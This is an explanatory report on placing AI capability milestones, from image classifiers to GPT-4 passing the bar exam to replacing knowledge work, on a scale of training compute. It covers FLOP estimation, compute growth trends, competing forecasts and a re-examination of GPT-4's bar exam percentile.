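# Placing AI capability milestones on a scale of training compute: from image classification to the bar exam to replacing knowledge work

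## Training compute, its growth, and the idea of a capability scale

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Some forecasters use it as a scale for AI progress. They take a capability milestone (a task or test that marks progress when an AI system first succeeds at it), work out how much computation went into training the system that succeeded, and place the milestone at that point on the scale. One common version uses three milestones. Programs that sort small images into categories sit low on the scale. A language model that passes the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, sits many powers of ten higher. A system that could replace knowledge workers, people who earn their living mainly by thinking and communicating and could do so remotely at a computer, would sit somewhere higher still. Nobody has yet observed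 where that last system sits, so the open question is how many powers of ten separate it from the bar exam, given how many separate the bar exam from image classification.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) names compute, data and algorithms as the fundamental factors in AI progress, and studies compute because it is the easiest to quantify. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. It also estimates that larger scale accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. Because roughly a third comes from other sources, some analysts prefer to use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year.

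### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a different unit that measures speed in operations per second. FLOP counts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Some older papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is about 10²⁰ FLOP.

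Developers sometimes publish a model's training compute. When they do not, outsiders can estimate it from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it.

The design-based estimate starts from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and from its training tokens, the words and pieces of words in its training text. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. This forward pass therefore costs about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the model. According to the derivation in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, it costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another for the signal it hands back to the layer before. Two operations forward and four backward make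 six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is 3 × 10²³. Some designs require adjustments to the formula. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. Image networks apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the formula uses the number of connections instead of the number of parameters.

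The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their advertised peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because processors wait for data from memory or other chips. It is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs, according to *Estimation*, the methods guide to Epoch AI's database.

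GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without stating its size, is an example. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, cites an analysis of leaked data according to which OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. At 30% to 50% utilisation, this gives a total of 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2 × 10²⁵.

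For a well-documented model, the two methods can be checked against each other. Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B for Epoch AI to use both. A total of 1.72 million chip-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²³, a difference of less than 10%. Most of the uncertainty in the record comes from missing inputs, with little from the arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore grades its entries using 90% intervals: a "confident" figure should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 30. GPT-4's figure is speculative because everything known about its hardware is second-hand.

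Both methods count only the compute used to train the final version of a model. They exclude abandoned runs and preliminary experiments, although a developer may need many of these to find a training recipe that works.

### How fast training compute has grown

Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952 and fitted trends to their training compute. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in computer chips. After that it doubled about every six months. Their fitted line rises from about 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2010 to 6 × 10²² in 2022, an increase of nearly eight orders of magnitude.

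An earlier estimate of faster growth, from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), is still cited. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. (AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, quotes a version that gives 3.5 months; the fitted line gave 3.43.) The trend did not last. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 took only about one and a half times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that had topped the 2018 chart.

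Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. In their reading, a group of exceptionally large corporate projects appeared from late 2015 onwards, two to three orders of magnitude above the earlier trend. Their compute then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. A single line drawn from the small academic models of 2012 to those projects is therefore very steep, while a line that starts from the projects is shallow. Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large group by intuition, justified the choice afterwards, and say they are not confident in the distinction.

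Epoch AI returned to the question with three times as many estimates and data up to May 2024. It found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. For frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest at their release, the factor was 5.3 a year over the whole period but fell to about 4.2 after 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3. Epoch AI summarized the growth as 4 to 5 times a year. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020.

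| Period | Systems | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | Milestone systems | 1.5× | 21 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2022 | Milestone systems | 4.4× | 5.6 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2012–2018 | Largest runs | 11.5× | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
| 2010–May 2024 | Notable models | 4.1× | 5.9 months | Epoch AI |
| 2018–May 2024 | Ten largest at release | 4.2× | 5.8 months | Epoch AI |
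| 2020–2026 | Frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

Apart from OpenAI's, the figures for growth since 2010 agree closely once they are in the same units, since doubling every six months means growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI also tested its summary figure of 4 to 5 times a year against known models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, that rate puts the largest model of March 2023 at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4. For December 2023 it gives 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that month, is 5 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch AI already knew the outcome when it ran this test. Using only models from before GPT-3, it would have found a growth rate anywhere from 3 to 7 times a year, and the projection would have been much less precise.

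If training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, the largest run gains an order of magnitude every 17 to 20 months. A forecaster who believes a milestone requires three orders of magnitude more compute can therefore expect it in about four or five years, provided that money, chips and electricity allow the growth to continue.

### The largest runs, and what developers no longer publish

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Grok 4 followed that summer at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. The estimate for Grok 4 is about 25 times that for GPT-4 and about 1,700 times that for GPT-3. Transformer mentions a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls it dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

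Grok 4's record from mid-2025 still stands more than a year later, although growth of 5 times a year would put the largest run of autumn 2026 at roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, and there is some evidence for this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took less compute for pretraining (the main run on text) than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Alternatively, developers may have done larger runs without publishing the compute figures. There is not enough public information to tell which explanation is right, and the dashboard's growth rate of 5 times a year does not help much because it is an average over the whole period since 2020.

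Secrecy is common enough to make the second explanation plausible. In November 2026 Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%, and a utilisation figure for 63. Outsiders studying the closed models of 2026 have to rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research, lists a study of how quickly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude 5 models respond to long inputs, and an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Neither gives a FLOP count for a particular model. A company's computing budget also pays for experiments and for inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the budget went into any one training run.

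When the inputs are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI did this for several language models when it compiled its list of those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These estimates are reasonable guesses at the size of a training run, but they are useless as evidence of how capability relates to compute, because they assume that relation. Epoch AI tells users of its data to leave them out of any such analysis, which removes some of the most capable models from the evidence.

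### What a mapping needs

To place milestones on this scale, a forecaster needs a measured quantity, a defined milestone and a rule that connects them.

Training compute is a good enough measure of large gaps between models but a poor measure of small ones. If two estimates each have Epoch AI's best grade, meaning they are accurate to within a factor of 3, or about half an order of magnitude, and their errors are independent, the gap between them is uncertain by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. That hardly matters when the gap is eight or ten orders of magnitude, but it matters a good deal between neighbouring generations. GPT-4 is about 1.8 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, yet at the bottom of the interval for speculative entries, it would have taken only about twice GPT-3's compute. The leaked chip count, if genuine, makes such a low value unlikely.

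Some milestones are much better defined than others. An image classifier has an error rate on a fixed set of pictures, and the bar exam has a pass mark, but "replacing knowledge workers" has no comparable measure. It could mean that one firm gives one job to a machine, or that AI systems can do nearly all remote work at a lower cost than people. These events might be several orders of magnitude apart in training compute.

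The hardest part is the rule that connects milestones to amounts of compute. Forecasters want to know a milestone's compute requirement, which is the least training compute needed to reach it with the methods of a given date. They usually know only how much compute the first system to reach it used. That figure is an upper bound on the requirement, since a smaller run with the same methods might also have succeeded.

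Extending the scale beyond the bar exam requires a further assumption. Image classification, the bar exam and knowledge work are ranked only by difficulty, so the number of powers of ten in compute between the first two does not indicate how many separate the bar exam from knowledge work. To estimate the second gap from the first, a forecaster also needs a numerical measure of capability that covers all three and changes with compute in a regular way. One candidate is a model's error in predicting text. Another is its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

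Even with such a measure, compute alone may not determine a model's place on the scale. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that assessors did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that xAI had tried to achieve by brute force what its competitors achieved with better algorithms.

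## The historical record: milestone systems and the compute that trained them

The most direct evidence for a mapping is a list of past systems, what they could do, and how much compute their training used. The figures below come from an Epoch AI table that covers 1950 to September 2025, except the figure for the six-layer network of 2010. Epoch AI does not list that network, so its figure comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and neuroscience and estimated its compute in 2022 for a ranking of artificial networks and animal brains.

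| Year | System | Task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| 2010 | Six-layer network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2011 | CNN Committee | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2014 | Adam network | Tiny photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |
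| 2015 | ResNet-152 | Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Go, against a top professional | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 2016 | NASv3 | Tiny photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Continuing a passage of text | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Many language tasks | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | The bar exam and many other tests | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

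The list broadly supports the idea of a scale, with digit classifiers near the bottom and GPT-4 at the top, but the individual positions are imprecise. Digit recognition covers more than four orders of magnitude, from LeNet-5 to a committee of networks that voted on each digit. The later systems made fewer mistakes, so part of that spread reflects a rising standard. The figure for the six-layer network is also rough. Cannell gives the network 12 million parameters and 60,000 training images. At six operations per parameter per image, one pass through the images takes 4.3 × 10¹² FLOP, so his total of 10¹⁴ amounts to about 23 passes. If the developers trained for longer than that, the network belongs higher on the scale.

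The range of training compute is even wider for CIFAR-10, where the entry that used the most compute used 3.5 million times as much as the entry that used the least. For the top entry, researchers at Google Brain used 800 processors to train and compare a great many candidate designs. That search for a better classifier of small images took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the same as training a program that beat one of the world's best Go players or a model that writes passable paragraphs.

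The Go programs show that estimates also depend on how compute is counted. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo Lee, above 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-3 seemed barely larger. Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which makes GPT-3 nearly 500 times larger. The lower figure probably leaves out the games the program played against itself. Whether to count those games as training is a matter of definition, and the choice changes the estimate by more than two orders of magnitude.

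### Taking the same step again

Suppose a forecaster assumes that knowledge work lies as far beyond the bar exam as the bar exam lies beyond image classification. Call the compute of the image classifier M and that of GPT-4 G. The step between them is a factor of G/M, and taking it again from GPT-4 gives

compute for knowledge work = G × (G/M) = G²/M

With AlexNet as the classifier, training compute rises by a factor of 45 million, or 7.65 orders of magnitude, between the first milestone and GPT-4. Another increase of the same size puts the third milestone at 9.4 × 10³² FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, Epoch AI's rate for frontier models since 2018, it will reach that level about 12 years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Both estimates depend on which classifier is used.

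| First milestone | Orders of magnitude to GPT-4 | Same step again (FLOP) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 12.9 | 1.6 × 10³⁸ | 2043 |
| Six-layer network (MNIST) | 11.3 | 4.4 × 10³⁶ | 2041 |
| Adam network (CIFAR-10) | 10.5 | 7.1 × 10³⁵ | 2040 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 7.65 | 9.4 × 10³² | 2035 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 6.3 | 4.4 × 10³¹ | 2033 |
| NASv3 (CIFAR-10) | 4.0 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 2029 |

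Choosing the six-layer digit network instead of AlexNet changes the answer by almost four orders of magnitude and six years. The systems in the table all classify images, yet their training compute spans nearly nine orders of magnitude. Someone could reasonably exclude NASv3 as an extravagant use of compute. It is harder to choose between AlexNet, which started the boom in image recognition, and ResNet-152, which came three years later, around when networks first beat people at the ImageNet test.

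The formula squares GPT-4's figure, G, so any error in G is also squared. Epoch AI's grade for G allows it to be wrong by a factor of 30, which would move the third milestone by a factor of 900.

A forecaster could have applied the same method in 2016, with Go as the halfway point between image classification and knowledge work. Go seemed a natural midpoint then, much as the bar exam does now. AlphaGo Lee took 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute than AlexNet, and another increase of that size would have put knowledge work at 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's PaLM 2 came within about 5% of that figure in 2023 and Meta's Llama 3-70B passed it in 2024, but neither replaced knowledge workers.

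### Compute used and compute required

The extrapolation would be unsound even with better arithmetic, because it is based on how much compute developers happened to use, not how much each milestone required. Developers who want to be first have little reason to minimise compute, and they cannot know the minimum in advance.

Poker programs have reached similar milestones with very different amounts of training compute. In 2017 two programs beat professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. Epoch AI puts Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, at 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and its partners, at 1.4 × 10¹⁹, about 40 times less. Two years later Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game, which is harder, with 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who used Libratus to place "professional poker" on the scale would have been almost four orders of magnitude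 too high. The gap was smaller in image recognition, where GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet contest with 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the runner-up, VGG, used about seven times as much. In Go, Epoch AI lists KataGo at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 80 times less than AlphaGo Lee, though that ratio depends on whether self-play games were counted the same way in both figures.

To put a lower bound as well as an upper bound on the compute a milestone requires, a forecaster would need examples of well-designed runs that used the best methods of the day and still fell short. The historical record contains few of them. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, gathered more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, reached a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to develop. Apart from the cost test, these criteria favour models that worked, so an expensive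 but failed attempt at some task in 2016 would probably not be recorded.

Comparing specialized systems with general ones adds another distortion. AlexNet learned only to classify photographs, while GPT-4 learned law along with chemistry, French, programming and much else. Nobody knows what share of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP the bar exam needed. Part of the gap in training compute between the two systems therefore reflects breadth, and a narrower program might have passed the exam with less compute. Knowledge work may well require breadth, in which case GPT-4's total is the right one to use but AlexNet is the wrong starting point.

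People also choose the milestones after the fact. They remember AlexNet because deep learning took over computer vision after it, and they cite the bar exam because a language model reportedly passed it. In 2012 nobody had chosen that exam as the next milestone. With enough achievements to choose from, it is easy to find three that look evenly spaced.

### Cannell's ranking of networks and brains

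Cannell tried to make up for the shortage of comparable points by adding animals. His 2022 ranking includes nine artificial networks and a set of animal brains and brain regions, and he argues that the capability of the best systems rises with total training compute. He treats an animal's period of learning as its training run, and estimates the compute by multiplying the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by a signalling rate of 100 per second and by the number of seconds to maturity. A roundworm with 10⁴ synapses matures in 10⁵ seconds, which gives 10¹¹ operations. A honey bee comes to 10¹⁷, a cat to 2 × 10²¹ and a raven to 2 × 10²². For a human, Cannell estimates that the brain's work is roughly equivalent to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on computer hardware, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP over the billion seconds to about age 30.

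He then extended the growth trends of Sevilla and colleagues to estimate when the largest training runs would match each animal. By this estimate, AI would become roughly as capable as a honey bee between 2012 and 2016, a raven between 2016 and 2024, and a human between 2026 and 2032. Allowing for ways the model might fail, Cannell gave a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would arrive by 2032.

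His numbers for the machines agree with Epoch AI's to within a factor of 1.5 for AlexNet, GPT-3, DeepMind's Atari-playing DQN, the original AlphaGo and DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. The exception is OpenAI's image model CLIP, for which Epoch AI gives ten times his figure. Even at that figure, CLIP falls between his estimates for a monkey's visual cortex and a human's, so his ranking doesn't change.

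The ranking by intelligence is the weaker part. Cannell concedes that direct comparisons between most of his networks are "mostly meaningless", because they specialise in different things. Few would dispute that a cat is cleverer than a roundworm, but nobody can say whether a Go program is cleverer than a lizard. Cannell says that he chose his examples before doing any calculations, yet he added the comparison of cats and ravens with a Minecraft-playing network in a later edit. Epoch AI's table also contains systems that would not fit the order, such as NASv3, which classified thumbnail images but used about as much compute as a cat's brain, by his count.

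Cannell responds that compute limits what a system can do but doesn't guarantee that the system will do it. His example is the last row of his table, the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and learned nothing. His count also leaves out what animals inherit from evolution. He defends this omission by arguing that the genome is too small to hold much learned skill, and that the human brain is essentially a primate brain scaled up and trained for longer, so it probably contains no special design that engineers would have to discover.

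If compute is only a limit, though, passing the human level removes one obstacle, and an unknown number of others may remain. GPT-4 passed that level in 2023, three years before Cannell's window opened, but it could not do a typical knowledge worker's job. Grok 4 used about 50 times the human figure. Cannell had allowed for some delay, expecting that new algorithms might be needed and that the chance of success would rise as more projects passed 10²⁵ FLOP and went well beyond it. His window has six years left. GPT-4's result does rule out the view that human-level compute is enough with any training method.

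### Counting orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, avoided comparing unlike systems by staying within one family of models. He called his method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). According to the summary on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he argues that language models went from roughly the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that another jump of similar size should follow by 2027 if the causes of the first continue.

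*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, attributes AI progress to three causes. Training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add about as much again. The third cause is "unhobbling", or removing restrictions that keep a model from using abilities it already has, such as by training a text predictor to hold a conversation or giving a chatbot the use of a computer. Aschenbrenner expects unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements", systems that join a company as a new remote colleague would. Buteau's summary of the essay puts the earlier jump at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute and the next at 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5.

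Epoch AI's figures confirm the size of the first jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training compute alone rose by 4.0 orders of magnitude, or one a year, so most of the gain came from scale. Aschenbrenner projects half that rate for compute after GPT-4, so better algorithms must supply about half of the next jump. If only compute counted, repeating the first jump would require 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which the largest training run would reach in 2029 if compute grew 4.2 times a year. Aschenbrenner's earlier date depends on a gain from algorithms being worth the same as an equal gain from compute. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who has worked on measuring such gains, doubts this in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He says that most of the important software improvements seem to work only at large scale, so they do not act as a simple multiplier.

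The compute part of the forecast has done reasonably well so far. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4 would put the largest training run at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and Grok 4, released that month, used 5 × 10²⁶. The same rate gives 1.2 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, a little over twice the compute of Grok 4, which is still the largest publicly known run.

The school-age comparisons are harder to defend. They imply that the two jumps are equal, but nobody has measured the distance from preschooler to high-schooler in the same units as the distance from high-schooler to professional. GPT-2 wrote grammatical paragraphs that no preschooler could write, but it lacked a small child's grasp of the physical world. Erdil objects that arguments of this kind extrapolate some impression of "intelligence" or "impressiveness", when it is unclear how impressive a system must be before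 it can do most remote jobs. In defence, Aschenbrenner writes that the people who trusted the trend lines correctly predicted the advances of the preceding few years while others called them crazy.

The dispute over unhobbling has more evidence behind it. In the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for unhobbling to Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He argued that turning a text predictor into ChatGPT had taken about 1% more compute, that reasoning had required almost as little, and that computer use might well be next. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only because of everything built before them. In 2015, a reasoning model would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and years of work on making models efficient. He added that five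 years before the interview, someone could have called the game-playing AlphaZero a small general intelligence that merely needed unhobbling with text, but that this would not have worked.

One case in Epoch AI's table bears on this. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from its earlier model V3. Epoch AI puts V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴, so the extra training used nearly a fifth as much compute as the original. That is well above 1%, but it is a very small difference on a scale of powers of ten. Patel is right that a large gain in ability can come with almost no movement along the scale. Besiroglu's point also holds, because nobody knows how small V3 could have been before the extra training stopped working.

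### How much compute each ability has cost

Erdil argued to Patel that AI has done so little of the world's paid work that there is no trend in full automation to extend. He and Besiroglu suggested instead listing the major abilities that AI has gained and asking how many more it needs for full automation. Besiroglu, explaining Erdil's view, estimated that AI gains roughly one such ability every three years, or "maybe one every three orders of magnitude of compute scaling". His examples were complex games, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. He thought the abilities still missing for remote work might include staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as a person does.

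If there are three such abilities and each requires three orders of magnitude more compute, the total is nine orders of magnitude. Besiroglu estimated that compute could grow by only three or four before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. The largest known run at the time was Grok 3's, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts his limit at about 10³⁰ FLOP. Repeating the step from AlexNet would put a third milestone at 9.4 × 10³² FLOP, which would be out of reach without much better methods or a much larger economy.

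The figure of three orders of magnitude per ability is uncertain, however. Besiroglu got it by dividing the nine or ten orders of magnitude of compute growth since AlexNet among three abilities. Epoch AI's figures give a similar total, 8.9 from AlexNet to Grok 3, but the individual steps are uneven. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Lee is 3.6 orders of magnitude, from there to GPT-3 is 2.2, and from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1 is only 1.1. R1 was not the first reasoning model, but OpenAI's o1, which came before it, has no compute estimate. If the three remaining abilities took about one order of magnitude each, they would fit under Besiroglu's limit, but at three each they would far exceed it. Three data points are too few to show which figure is right, and the answer determines whether compute growth can produce a remote worker.

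Erdil's written case relies on revenue rather than this figure. He estimates that work people could do remotely earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and he treats AI revenue of that size as a sign of full automation. To project when AI revenue would get there, he used the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially at its past rate, it would reach the threshold in seven to eight years, but since early 2023 it had grown linearly, by about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. Erdil expected growth to fall between those two paths and settled on a median of about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten. He gave Patel a date of 2045 for a system that could do literally everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier.

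Growth since then has been closer to the faster trend. Fortune reported in August 2026, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, that revenue had risen 106% in a year. Annualised revenue therefore grew by an average of about $50 billion each quarter, two and a half times the straight-line rate. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032, about when Erdil calculated it would without a slowdown. Buyers may be spending ahead of any return, so chip revenue reflects what they expect of AI as well as what it earns.

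Erdil had already moved in that direction. In a podcast with Matthew Barnett, recorded while both worked at Epoch AI, he said that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and about the revenue of AI companies. His estimate of the time until a system could do any remote job had fallen from 40 years in late 2023 to 30, and his April 2025 essay put it at 20. Barnett, who expected such a system much sooner, asked why Erdil didn't make one large revision, since all his revisions had shortened the estimate. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to show a bias, and that progress had been slowest in the abilities that matter most for the economy.

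Erdil's reason for singling out those abilities is also an objection to any scale that ranks milestones by how hard people find them. Chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of added compute and better software to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap suggests that evolution never tuned people for chess and that the best human players are therefore beatable. Evolution has probably tuned people heavily for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects or adjusting a plan when circumstances change, so matching people at these should take more compute. Erdil grants that there are counterexamples, but if he is broadly right, an exam that sorts people by a rare skill is a poor guide to the compute needed for the ordinary abilities people use for most of a working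 day.

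## The bar exam and other human tests as milestones

An exam is a more exact milestone than beating a Go champion or writing a passable paragraph because it has a fixed format, a pass mark and a record of how people score. Researchers have examined the bar exam result more closely than most AI milestones. Their work is relevant to Erdil's objection that an exam which sorts people by a rare skill is a poor guide to ordinary work.

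### How the exam works

Each American state licenses its own lawyers, but most states have adopted the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The version that GPT-4 took lasts 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from the Multistate Bar Examination, which has 200 multiple-choice questions. Most of these describe an invented situation, often including irrelevant detail, and a candidate has less than two minutes to choose among four answers. According to NCBE's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, essays make up another 30% of the score and two performance tests the remaining 20%. In a performance test, the candidate has 90 minutes to write a document such as a memo, using a case file and a small library of legal materials.

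State examiners grade the written answers. NCBE then rescales those grades so the written half has about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice half. Individual parts generally have no minimum score, so a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another.

Each state sets its own pass mark. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) lists marks from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, with 270 enough in the vast majority of states that use the exam. States also change their marks, as Alaska did in February 2023 when it lowered its mark from 280 to 270, according to NCBE. About one candidate in five fails at the first attempt.

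### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave the bar exam's multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that came before GPT-4. They ran 107 practice exams with different instructions and settings. The model did best when asked to rank its top three answers, and got 50.3% right with the most favourable settings. Guessing would score 25%, and the average student gets 68%. A score of roughly 60% can be enough to pass in states such as New York if the written half is equally good. GPT-3.5 reached that level in evidence and torts (the law of civil wrongs) but scored 35% in criminal law. Further training on 200 practice questions made it worse. Bommarito and Katz nevertheless predicted that a language model could pass within 18 months.

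OpenAI announced at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulation, gave the model 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. The total of 297 would pass in every state that uses the exam. An early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, scored 213.

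The multiple-choice result has held up. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) repeated the test 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, compared with the original 75.7%. He also found that GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given sample questions and worked answers. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test takers, so better instructions raised GPT-4 by 23 percentile points without any change in its training compute.

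The written score is less reliable. Two of the researchers graded the answers themselves, using sample answers published by state bar associations. Official graders work from a detailed scoring guide, don't know whose answers they are reading, and practise on a common set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the written questions one part at a time, which produced fuller answers. They acknowledge that their grading was subjective but say they tried to be conservative. GPT-4 finished 27 points above the usual pass mark, so only a large grading error could have turned a fail into a pass, and Martínez accepts that it passed.

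### Why GPT-4's percentile depends on the comparison

Martínez mainly challenged the "top 10%" claim. OpenAI's technical report attributes its percentiles to official score distributions, but he found that none of the sources it lists covers the Uniform Bar Exam, and NCBE does not publish percentiles for it. OpenAI most likely based the figure on charts for the Illinois bar exam, which was similar but not identical to the uniform exam. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

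However, the same score earns a higher percentile in February than in July, because more of the February candidates are repeating the exam and repeaters score much lower on average. Most people first sit the exam in July, and those who fail can try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against groups with progressively fewer weak candidates.

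| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume normally distributed scores. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score below GPT-4, including about 31 who score below 270 and fail. Among the 69 who pass, GPT-4 outscores 31, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, but his results and this arithmetic support 45%.) GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and only the comparison group changes.

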